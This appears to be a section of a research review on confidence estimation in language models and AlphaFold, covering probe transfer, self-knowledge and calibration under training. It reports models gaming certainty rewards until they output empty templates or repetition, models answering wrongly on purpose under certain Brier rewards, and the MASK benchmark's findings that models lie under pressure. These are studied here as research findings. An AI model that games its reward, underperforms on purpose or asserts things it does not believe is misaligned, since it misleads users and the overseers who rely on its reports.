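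Poor transfer therefore comes partly from narrow training sets, where the probe can learn a cue that goes with right answers only in that dataset. Cencerrado and colleagues also found poor transfer when they trained on a single narrow topic instead of general trivia. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three datasets together raised the AUROC on a fourth by 23 to 42 points for models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, but by at most 5 points for the much older GPT-2. Ni and colleagues report a similar benefit from broader training, using few answers marked for correctness. Their confidence head, trained first on agreement labels for a large mixture of questions, did better on MMLU, which it hadn't trained on, than one trained on correctness labels alone.

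Studies also differ in how far their test data is from the training data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes and tested them on data increasingly far from what they were trained on. These probes use activations from the whole answer, so, like P(True), they evaluate an answer that has already been written. Their performance is measured by the prediction-rejection ratio, which is how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves when the least trusted are discarded first, scaled so that a perfect ordering gets 1 and a random one gets 0.

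| Training data | Best simple probe, short answers | Same probe, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who tested only the second row on short answers could reasonably conclude that transfer is good, but the last row alone could suggest that it is poor. Stacey and colleagues found that 54% of the earlier papers they surveyed tested only one type of shift, and no two used the same combination of datasets.

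The results also depend on how answers are marked. Stacey and colleagues mainly used a program that scores whether an answer is consistent with the reference. With that program, the short-answer probe kept 51% to 56% of its original score on different tasks, compared with 66% to 71% when a language model judged the answers.

For short answers, the probability the model assigned to its own answer scored 0.57. This measure needs no training of its own, so no task falls outside its training distribution. It beat the probes in almost every test outside their training data. But it was no better than chance on long answers, and it is available only after the model has answered, so it can't replace P(IK).

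The same method can transfer well in one model and badly in another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe on Llama was 19 points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome, and still 15 points more accurate on datasets it hadn't trained on. For Gemma and Qwen, the transferred probes did worse than this baseline on average. Transfer between two tasks can also work better in one direction than the other. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict the outcome when a model checks an answer. A probe trained on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, reached an AUROC of 0.934 on TriviaQA, but a probe trained on TriviaQA reached only 0.587 on MNLI.

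A claim that correctness probes "generalise" means little without details of the training mixture, how much the test differs from it, the marking method and the model. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that heads trained on varied factual questions usually rank answers to other short factual questions well by how likely they are to be correct, but are much less reliable on multi-step reasoning problems and long answers. Calibration has to be checked again on each new task.

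### Self-knowledge or the difficulty of the question

P(IK) is meant to estimate what a particular model knows. A head could get good results without any such information, by recognising that some questions are hard for every model. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but only 40 of those are the same questions. A head that reads nothing but general difficulty might give these estimates:

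| Questions | Number | Head's estimate | A's correct answers | B's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 40 | 100% | 40 | 40 |
| Only A knows | 20 | 50% | 20 | 0 |
| Only B knows | 20 | 50% | 0 | 20 |
| Hard for both | 20 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The head assigns 50% to each of the 40 questions where models A and B differ, and each model gets 20 of them right. The head is perfectly calibrated for both models, with an AUROC of 0.92 for each, but its estimates on these questions don't distinguish between the models.

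Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design and gave each its own P(IK) head. Model A had learned from four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, and model B from one copy mixed with lower-quality web text. The useful questions for a test are those that only one model answered correctly. On TriviaQA, there were 650 that only model A got right and 826 that only model B did.

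| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Among questions that only one of the two models could answer, each head gave higher estimates to those its own model could answer, so it contained some information about that model. But the difference was only 5 to 7 points.

Each model was also trained to predict the other's successes. For A's answers, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model the training started from. For B's answers, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. If a head depended mainly on private knowledge, the outside model should have done much worse in both cases.

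Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger models and found no advantage for self-prediction. Given only the MMLU questions, Llama3-70B was 77.6% accurate at predicting whether it would answer them correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B was 78.2% accurate at predicting Llama's success. But Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would be about as accurate. The two models' similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that they had equal information.

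The evidence for learning from other models' records is stronger. An estimator trained on eight models' answers had an AUROC of 0.867 when judging Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.835 for Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. The shared estimator also worked on two models absent from its training. Because it was trained on far more examples than the single-model version, the result doesn't rule out self-knowledge, but it suggests that adding examples from other models helps more than self-knowledge does.

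Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, explain why tests on all questions can miss self-knowledge. The models they compared, mostly of 7 to 9 billion parameters, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Because of this overlap, activations that carry information about an outside model's own success can also predict the target's. If A and B in the example above agreed on 80 questions instead of 60, the head that reads only difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.98.

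The researchers trained probes on all questions and looked at the disputed ones separately. On factual questions, a probe on the target model's own activations beat the best outside probe by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three smaller models, averaged over layers. At the best layers, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.08. The advantage was absent in the early layers and appeared about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that it reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. On maths problems, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

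The size of this advantage probably overstates the target's self-knowledge. If an outside probe has partly learned to predict whether the outside model is right, that information pushes its predictions about the target in the wrong direction on disputed questions, where one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, and so lowers its score. But this can only happen if the outside model's activations contain information about that model in particular, so the result still supports some model-specific knowledge of facts.

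Cencerrado and colleagues offer another argument for self-knowledge. A program given only the text of the questions predicted success on trivia slightly better than the activation probe for five of the six models, but it usually transferred worse to other topics. This shows that the activations contain information that transfers better than a summary of the question's text. That information may not be about the model itself, though, because another language model's activations might transfer just as well.

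Together, these tests suggest that P(IK) mostly estimates how hard a question is for similar models, with a small correction for what the particular model remembers. That is enough for deciding when to look something up, but much less useful for choosing which of two similar models to ask.

### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Developers turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite OpenAI's report on its 2023 model GPT-4 as also showing that further training damaged calibration, even where accuracy improved.

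Rewarding a model only for correct answers can stop its answer probabilities from matching how often those answers are right. Suppose that, among questions that look alike to the model, option A is right on 70% and option B on the other 30%. If the model chooses A 70% of the time and B the rest, it is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. If it always chooses A, it is right on 70%. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right on only 70% of the questions.

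Some of this damage is reversible. Kadavath and colleagues largely restored the RLHF models' calibration on three sets of questions by raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities. The adjustment raises every probability to the power 1/2.5 and rescales the results to add up to 1, so it would turn 89% and 11% back into about 70% and 30%. It works only if training has sharpened all the probabilities in roughly the same way. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort them in ways that no single temperature can correct.

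*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes much of assistants' miscalibration to the way they judge their own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that assistants are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. An assistant's P(True) figure therefore depends on how the conversation presents the answer.

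Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can also increase overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, training Qwen3-8B on maths raised its average confidence, and its overconfidence error on the AIME, a difficult American maths competition, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The model was already very overconfident before this training, which added relatively little. The test used only the 30 problems from one year's competition, so the exact increase is uncertain. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites several other studies that found the same effect, and it changes the training method to improve accuracy and calibration together.

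*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares this kind of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy more, but supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration, even on unfamiliar data. The paper attributes the difference in calibration to the base model, which already gives its final decision a very high probability in almost all its attempts. Because rewards can only make some attempts more common than others, reinforcement learning has too few cautious attempts to reinforce.

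*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, by contrast, lists supervised fine-tuning among the causes of poor calibration. The two findings may concern different kinds of training example. With labelled decisions, cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule applied directly to the model's probability for each decision. Training on well-written chat answers teaches the model to write like its examples, which doesn't necessarily improve its estimates of how likely it is to be right.

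### Figures for recent models

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that the field generally doesn't measure calibration, and the ConfidenceBench ranking of 2026's commercial models doesn't score it separately. Separate calibration figures are easier to find for open models, which researchers can test themselves. Xiao and colleagues took three assistants from 2024 and 2025 and compared their own P(True) on MMLU with an estimator the researchers had also trained on other models' answers.

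| Model answering | Own P(True): ECE | Own P(True): AUROC | Trained estimator: ECE | Trained estimator: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.200 | 0.584 | 0.025 | 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 | 0.643 | 0.017 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 | 0.861 | 0.029 | 0.877 |

Further training evidently leaves some assistants more miscalibrated than others, and a much larger model can be worse calibrated than a small one. The trained estimator was well calibrated for all three models. A separate estimator can therefore be well calibrated even when a model's own probabilities are not, as long as developers train the estimator on the finished model's answers or similar ones.

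*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that estimate the same quantity as P(IK). On 500 competition maths problems, the mean squared error was 0.037 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, 0.047 for Qwen3-8B and 0.022 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which means the estimates were typically off by about 19, 22 and 15 percentage points. The probes were about as accurate as sampling one answer, marking it, and reporting 100% if it was right and 0% if it was wrong, which gave errors of 0.035, 0.054 and 0.024. Unlike that method, a trained probe needs no answer key. These errors aren't comparable with ordinary Brier scores, which also include the p(1 − p) term for the uncertainty of a single answer.

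### When the model changes under the head

A confidence head fitted before preference training or reinforcement learning may be wrong afterwards, even if developers leave it unchanged, because its labels recorded how often the old model was right. If further training raises the success rate on a kind of question from 40% to 70%, and the head still outputs 40%, its estimate is 30 percentage points too low.

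Further training also changes the head's inputs. Suppose a head reads two activations, a and b, and converts 2a − b into a probability with a logistic curve. If both are 1, its output is 73%. If training moves them to 0.5 and 1.5 for the same question, its output is 38%, whether or not the model has become less likely to answer correctly. An estimator that reads only text avoids this problem, but its record of the model's successes still goes out of date.

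Sharpening causes an error that is harder to correct. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a model answers each of two questions correctly 40% of the time. Its wrong answers vary on one question but are all the same on the other. Reinforcement learning then sharpens the model's probabilities by the amount that a temperature of 2.5 would undo.

| Question | Old probabilities (right answer first) | Old success rate | New success rate |
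|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered wrong answers | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 40% | 65% |
| One repeated wrong answer | 40%, 60% | 40% | 27% |

The old head should report 40% for both questions, which would now be too low for one and too high for the other. A curve that maps old estimates to new ones, like the one Xiao and colleagues fitted for TriviaQA, can't correct this error because it must give both questions the same value. Correcting it requires retraining the head on the new model's answers.

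AlphaFold 2 largely avoids the problem because its pLDDT head trains alongside the network. Developers of language models could do the same, but they would have to keep sampling and grading fresh answers throughout training. If they fit a confidence head only once, it is safest to do so after all other training.

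## What happens when a confidence score becomes the target

A biologist might check a protein's pLDDT, a confidence score, before trusting its predicted structure. She might also generate 25 structures and keep the one with the highest pLDDT, or repeatedly alter the protein's sequence and keep each change that raises pLDDT. Checking the score doesn't change the set of predictions, but the other two uses do, and they can favour predictions unlike those on which researchers tested the score's calibration.

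### Choosing and searching

Choosing candidates by a calibrated score is harmless if they come from the population on which the score is calibrated. If 95% of candidates with a score of 95 are right, someone who keeps only those candidates will be right 95% of the time. This also holds for someone who picks the highest-scoring of thousands of unrelated candidates. The highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly because of luck, but the 95% already includes candidates that scored 95 by luck.

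Choosing among several answers to the same question is riskier, because it changes the mix of questions behind the high-confidence answers. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. The model gives 90% confidence to nine in ten of its answers to easy questions, and 95% of those are right. It gives 90% confidence to only one in ten of its answers to hard questions, and 45% of those are right. All other answers get lower confidence. If the model answers each question once, the 90% is calibrated, since 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. But if it answers each question 50 times and keeps its most confident answer, nearly every hard question will also yield an answer at 90%. About half of the chosen answers will then be to hard questions, and only about 70% of all chosen answers will be right.

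Choosing the answer with the highest confidence score can still yield a good answer, even if the score overstates how good it is. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers per question from the model they had trained with a Brier reward. When they kept the most confident answer, accuracy rose with the number of samples, and a vote weighted by confidence was more accurate still. But for fold-switching proteins, choosing by confidence made the selection worse.

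Searching can do much more damage. Suppose a designer has 10,000 candidate proteins, of which 9,900 are ordinary and 100 are odd, meaning unlike anything in the predictor's training data.

| | Candidates scoring above 95 | Share that are right | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 198 | 95% | 188 |
| Odd | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Together | 208 | 91% | 190 |

A designer who chooses all 208 is right about 91% of the time. Suppose a program searches for high scores and ends at an odd candidate nine times in ten. Odd candidates are right 20% of the time and the others 95%, so the program's designs are right 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 95% = 27.5% of the time. The score is as accurate as before on each kind of candidate, and only the mix has changed. The score was already miscalibrated for the odd candidates, and the search makes the problem worse by turning that tiny subgroup into the majority.

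A search can favour odd candidates because it follows whatever small changes raise the score, regardless of how common the resulting candidates are. A chain of 100 residues has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, and natural proteins are a minute share of them, so a search from a random sequence starts far from anything in the training data.

### Proteins designed to raise AlphaFold's confidence

*Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies* (Wicky, Milles and colleagues, 2022) describes a search of this kind for new proteins in which several identical chains form a ring. The program started from a random sequence and made random changes to it. After each change, AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure, and the program scored it by combining pLDDT, pTM and a measure of symmetry. The search usually settled on a symmetrical structure with high confidence scores within a few hundred steps.

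The researchers tested 150 of these designs in bacteria. All the designs had pLDDT and pTM scores above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, but virtually none produced a useful amount of soluble protein. Of the few that were slightly soluble, none had both the intended number of chains and a signal consistent with the predicted fold. Wicky and colleagues suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which exploit quirks of AlphaFold and have unrealistic physical properties.

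The researchers then kept the predicted backbones but discarded the sequences. They used a separate network, ProteinMPNN, to generate 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone. ProteinMPNN was trained on experimental structures to predict which amino acids suit a given backbone, and it didn't use AlphaFold's confidence. The researchers then used AlphaFold to check the new sequences. Its score had earlier guided hundreds of search steps, but now it only filtered a few dozen candidates from ProteinMPNN.

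| | Original sequences | Redesigned sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Designs tested | 150 | 96 |
| Median soluble yield per litre of culture | 9 mg | 247 mg |
| Expressed at high levels | virtually none | 71 (74%) |
| Consistent with the intended size | – | 50 (52%) |
| Correct number of chains confirmed | – | at least 21 (22%) |

The same experiment appears in *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022), with 73 soluble designs instead of 71. Wicky and colleagues also tried to crystallise 19 of the redesigned proteins and solved seven structures. These differed from the designs by a median of only 0.6 Å, so the search had found workable backbones but paired them with bad sequences.

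The comparison wasn't perfectly even, because the redesigned proteins had to pass a slightly stricter pLDDT threshold and match the original backbone. ProteinMPNN may also favour soluble sequences in general, and pLDDT doesn't predict solubility. Most of the original sequences never yielded a structure to compare with the prediction, so the experiment couldn't measure how far their pLDDT was from the true lDDT.

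A second structure predictor, RoseTTAFold2, provides more direct evidence that the search had exploited AlphaFold. Its confidence was low for most of the original sequences, but it successfully predicted almost all the redesigned ones. A check like this could have rejected many of the bad designs. In the invented example, suppose a second predictor accepts 90% of the ordinary high scorers and 10% of the odd ones, whether or not they are right. Of 100 designs from the search, 9 of the 10 ordinary ones and 9 of the 90 odd ones would pass, raising the share that are right from 27.5% to 57.5%. The benefit would shrink if the designer also searched for sequences that scored well on the second predictor.

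### Design pipelines since 2022

Later pipelines have kept the search for a backbone separate from the design of its sequence. *AlphaDesign* searches with AlphaFold's confidence, then redesigns the sequences with another model trained on the PDB, a step it calls "a crucial ingredient". It checks the results with both AlphaFold and a second predictor, ESMfold. *ProteinMCP* describes a similar order in BindCraft, a program for designing proteins that bind a chosen target. A version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes generates the backbone, ProteinMPNN optimises the sequence, and AlphaFold 2 filters the results. Because the generator and the filter are closely related, they may make some of the same errors with high confidence.

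For binding proteins, designers usually filter on scores for the interface between the two chains. These include the average PAE between residues in different chains, ipTM, and ipSAE, which is calculated like ipTM but counts only the residue pairs with low predicted error. According to the Australian Protein Design Initiative's *Scores for assessing predicted structures*, such scores help separate binders from non-binders, but none strongly predicts how tightly a good binder will bind.

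Laboratory tests support using the scores as filters. In *AI-enabled discovery and biochemical optimization of minibinders targeting cancer cell-surface proteins*, better scores were associated with more experimental successes, though the success rate varied widely among three related targets. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* attributes its low success rate partly to a weak filter. One of its antibodies attached to the right part of a coronavirus protein but in the wrong orientation. AlphaFold 3, released after the design work, predicted the actual orientation and would have led the designers to reject that antibody.

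Filters can still miss a fault that a generator produces regularly. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* compares binders designed for use on engineered immune cells. Those from a workflow based on RFdiffusion contained more alanine, an amino acid with a very small side chain, than those from BindCraft. The researchers think this left the binding surfaces poorly packed, which weakened binding even in designs that passed the recommended filters. Binders with an ipSAE above 0.85 had the highest success rate, but the researchers found that threshold in binders they had already tested, so it may work less well on new ones.

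### AlphaFold's training on its own predictions

Jumper and colleagues also used confidence to choose training data for AlphaFold 2, in a process called self-distillation. They used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 varied sequences from a protein database and kept a high-confidence subset. They then trained a new network of the same design on a mixture of these predictions and experimental structures. They selected predictions by confidence but did not alter the sequences to raise their scores.

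Self-distillation considerably improved accuracy, although the new labels came from the network itself. The database sequences were more varied than the proteins with known structures. The new network also had a harder task, because it had to reproduce the old network's predicted structure from only part of the protein and a random selection of the related sequences. This trains the new network to predict structures from less evidence.

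The confidence filter improves the labels. Suppose the old network correctly predicts about 70% of all sequences and about 95% of those it predicts with high confidence. Keeping only the confident predictions cuts the share of wrong labels from about 30% to about 5%.

When a confidence filter selects predictions for training a new network, the errors that remain are ones the original network made with high confidence. Suppose it confidently predicts the same wrong shape for 20 distantly related proteins. All 20 predictions pass the filter, and the new network learns the wrong shape from them, possibly with no experimental structure to contradict them. The filter also discards correct predictions made with low confidence. Repeating the process could make the network still more confident in the wrong shape.

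AlphaFold 2 has some protection against this. Experimental structures stayed in the training data, and the pLDDT head learned only from them, so a wrong label couldn't directly teach the head to score that shape highly. The final network's pLDDT was also close to calibrated on newly solved proteins, which suggests that such errors are uncommon in proteins of that kind. This test can't detect errors in protein families with no solved structure.

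### Language models rewarded for confidence

Suppose a language model states a confidence q in each answer, and its reward is q. Its best strategy is to state 100% every time, whatever the chance of being right. Adding 1 to the reward for a right answer gives the model a reason to answer well, but not to report its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues use a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score. Under that reward, stating 100% for an answer with a 30% chance of being right lowers the expected reward by 0.49 compared with stating 30%.

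Several research groups have rewarded a related quantity, the certainty of the model's token probabilities. It requires no answer key, so developers could use it on problems without known answers. Intuitor, a method from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards "self-certainty". For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the self-certainty at one position is

c = −(1/V) Σ_v ln(V p_v)

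and the reward is the average over the whole response. With only two possible tokens, c is 0 if the probabilities are 50% and 50%, 0.51 if they are 90% and 10%, and 1.61 if they are 99% and 1%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is right.

This reward can improve accuracy at first. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains from training without correct answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Intuitor on three small models. With this training, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 12 benchmarks rose from 24.0% to 34.5%, close to the 36.1% it reached when trained with correct answers. However, the 34.5% comes from the saved version with the highest validation accuracy, and finding that version requires an answer key.

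With further training, accuracy fell, and on two of the three models it dropped to zero on the validation problems while self-certainty kept rising. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on certainty or agreement. Nearly all the settings tested eventually failed, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 steps.

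Their analysis helps explain the early rise. One of the five rewards favours whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose each round of training doubles the odds of that answer, and the model again starts with two questions that it answers correctly 40% of the time, one where its wrong answers vary and one where it always gives the same wrong answer.

| Round | Right, scattered wrong answers | Right, one repeated wrong answer | Average |
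|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 57% | 25% | 41% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% | 44% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% | 46% |

Average accuracy improves although the model has learned no new facts, and its error on the second question becomes almost permanent. He and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a model on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a certainty reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two answers and made one correct answer wrong. But training on six problems where the favoured answer was mostly wrong still led the model to solve two problems it hadn't trained on.

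Accuracy can fall to zero if the model finds text that is highly predictable but doesn't solve the problem. Strengthening initial answers can't explain such a fall, because the model would keep the answers that were right at the start. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a model rewarded only for self-certainty ended up writing templates of about 100 tokens. Other certainty rewards tested by He and colleagues led to very short answers or endless repetition. Like the insoluble protein sequences, such text scores highly but differs from the outputs for which confidence had correlated with correctness.

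Rewarding a model for certainty can also damage its calibration when it is still rewarded for right answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training on correctness caused overconfidence. Adding a term that favoured more certain predictions made the overconfidence worse, while a term that favoured less certain ones reduced it.

Lu and colleagues limited the decline without an answer key. Their method ranks each response's tokens by certainty and compares responses to the same question at several levels of this ranking, from the most certain tokens to the least. A response gets a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others, so a few extremely certain tokens aren't enough for a high reward. The final version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.2% on the 12 benchmarks. But the reward still measures certainty, so a confidently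 wrong response can still be rewarded.

### When a proper score is the target

Some rewards based on proper scores still give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan and colleagues tested whether a model does this in practice, using Qwen2.5-3B and HotpotQA questions with some of the source text removed.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
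| Correctness | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Brier alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the double penalty, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%, which is consistent with accuracy falling less on easy questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. A user might accept that, but the model missed many questions it would otherwise have got right. The incentive doesn't always have this effect, as the double penalty barely changed accuracy on BigMath, a set of maths problems.

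A sound reward may also have little effect on the confidence a model states, because many models rarely state low confidence, which leaves reinforcement learning few examples of it to reinforce. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models trained with calibration rewards still used only a few high values. Their choice among these values shifted until their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy, but they didn't learn to state higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones.

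*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method of Damani and colleagues on a 14-billion-parameter model. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93%, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The incentive to change was small, because for an answer with a 75% chance of being right, lowering the stated confidence from 92% to 75% raises the expected reward by only 0.03, compared with 1 for a right answer. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly, so the reward may still work on such a model. Their own method, supervised fine-tuning, reduced the same model's calibration error to 0.03.

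## Whether calibrated confidence amounts to honesty

Weather forecasters faced a version of this question long before anyone trained a confidence head. In *What is a good forecast?*, Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. "Consistency" is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's own judgement, "quality" is how well it matches the weather that follows, and "value" is what people gain by acting on it. According to *Forecast verification*, a guide to the field, this judgement is the best one the forecaster can form from what they know, so a poorly informed forecaster can still be perfectly consistent.

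Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of rain is 10% but announces 30%, because the public complains more about unexpected rain than about unexpected sunshine. That forecast is inconsistent with the forecaster's belief. Murphy showed that such inconsistency also affects a forecast's quality and value. If 10% was the right figure, announcing 30% raises the expected Brier penalty from 0.09 to 0.13. A farmer who covers her crops whenever the chance of rain is at least 20% will cover them on days when the chance is only 10% and covering them isn't worth the cost.

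Consistency is the closest thing to honesty in this scheme, but calibration is part of quality, as Brooks and Doswell (1996) classify it in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*. They compared temperature forecasts for 590 days in Oklahoma City with the observed temperatures, and could measure bias, typical error and calibration. They could not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters' judgements, which they note is usually the case.

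### Calibration as a narrow kind of honesty

The argument for counting an outcome-trained estimate as honest starts from incentives. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write that proper scoring rules encourage a forecaster "to make careful assessments and to be honest". A human forecaster may still have other motives, such as avoiding complaints, but training a confidence head by cross-entropy only moves its output towards the probability that best fits the outcomes, given the information the head uses. If a system's judgement is the estimate it computes from the evidence, then the head's output is that judgement.

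Some machine-learning researchers define honesty in similar terms. Ni and colleagues use "honesty alignment" for a model's ability to recognise what it knows and express its confidence faithfully. They formally require the model's stated confidence on each question to equal its expected accuracy on that question. This is stricter than calibration, because the model described earlier, which always gives 70%, would miss the target on most questions.

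However, the formula compares the report with the model's performance and has no term for what the model believes, so it measures what Murphy calls quality. Ni and colleagues' two-stage training method illustrates the difference. In the earlier example of a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer, the first stage trains the head on agreement between answers, which they call the model's internal confidence, and teaches it to report 0.8. The second stage trains it on correctness and teaches it to report 0.1.

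The second report is far more accurate, but if agreement is the model's internal confidence, the report now contradicts that confidence. One could reply that the second stage gave the model a better judgement, which the model then reports. The training data can't show which description is right, because correctness labels reward a report of 0.1 under either.

The argument from incentives also applies too widely. If the output is the judgement by definition, then a badly miscalibrated head is as honest as a well-calibrated one, because this narrow honesty comes from the definition and not from calibration.

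### Self-knowledge as a precondition

Kadavath and colleagues argue more modestly that an honest system has to evaluate its confidence in its own knowledge accurately and faithfully, so the ability to recognise what it does and doesn't know is a prerequisite for honesty. If nothing in a model distinguishes a fact it has learned from a guess, training it to use candid language won't make its statements of confidence informative. Calibration is evidence of that ability. They write that a model that gives calibrated answers about whether it knows things "must know something about what it knows".

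Calibration alone doesn't show that a confidence estimate is an honest self-report, because a head can be calibrated by always outputting the model's average success rate. Kadavath and colleagues trained heads that tended to give higher confidence on questions the model could answer than on those it couldn't, which is better evidence. But the researchers acknowledge that a head may learn how hard a question is in general rather than what its own model knows, so they tested two models against each other.

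Whether honesty requires self-knowledge also depends on how honesty is defined. Kadavath and colleagues use the term broadly, to include self-knowledge, explainability (whether a system reveals its reasoning completely and faithfully) and non-deceptiveness, so poor self-knowledge is itself a failure of honesty. For Evans and colleagues, a system is honest if it believes whatever it states, so an expert with no idea of her own limits can be perfectly honest, although her reports of her confidence are not much use to anyone else.

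Some kinds of deception, such as concealing doubts, also require a model to represent those doubts in some way. Ren and colleagues distinguish a model's capabilities from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do under given conditions. An accurate P(IK) is evidence of a capability. Kadavath and colleagues say that their work doesn't address models that learn to deceive, for example to get higher ratings from people. They add that intentional deception would counteract the trends they found.

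### Honesty as a match between belief and assertion

Ren and colleagues define lying as stating something that differs from one's belief, intending someone to accept it as true. Their MASK benchmark counts a lie when a model under pressure contradicts the consistent answer it gives to neutral questions. They ask the neutral question three times, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts, and use another language model to identify which version of the fact each response supports.

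The benchmark has 1,500 examples. Among ten well-known models released in 2024 and early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. Highly capable models generally got more than 70% of the facts right when asked neutrally, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the falsehoods. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4% of them. They built the intent to mislead into the tasks rather than checking for it in each response, so some individual cases could be disputed.

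The MASK benchmark reveals little about confidence. If a model gives conflicting answers to neutral prompts, MASK treats it as having no belief on that question and doesn't count anything it says under pressure as a lie. A model that gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time can therefore assert the first flatly without penalty, even though users most need a confidence estimate on such questions. A good MASK score and good calibration are only weak evidence of each other.

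If honesty depends on belief and calibration depends on outcomes, all four combinations are possible.

| | Calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | A forecaster who says 70% when she believes 70%, and is right 70% of the time | An expert who sincerely reports 95% confidence in each of 100 answers, of which 75 are right |
| Not honest | A doctor who believes that half his patients have a 10% risk of a tumour and half a 50% risk, but tells them all 30% | A seller who thinks each machine has a 40% chance of lasting ten years but tells buyers 90%, when 40% of the machines last that long |

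If the doctor has 100 patients and his private judgements are correct, about 5 + 25 = 30 of them have a tumour. He told everyone 30%, so his record looks perfectly calibrated, yet every patient heard a figure 20 points away from what he thought. Hartline and colleagues also use a doctor to explain why the choice of measure matters. They prove that under the calibration measures that predate theirs, replacing a set of forecasts with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. If a hospital judged its doctors by such a measure, they would have a reason to do what this doctor did. The earlier forecaster who said 50% for an event she knew to be impossible belongs in the same cell as this doctor.

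The sincere expert can do as much damage as a liar, because her clients will rely on answers that are wrong a quarter of the time. Feedback on her record might correct her overconfidence, but the doctor already knows the right figures and would share them only if his incentives changed.

### A calibrated number beside an unqualified sentence

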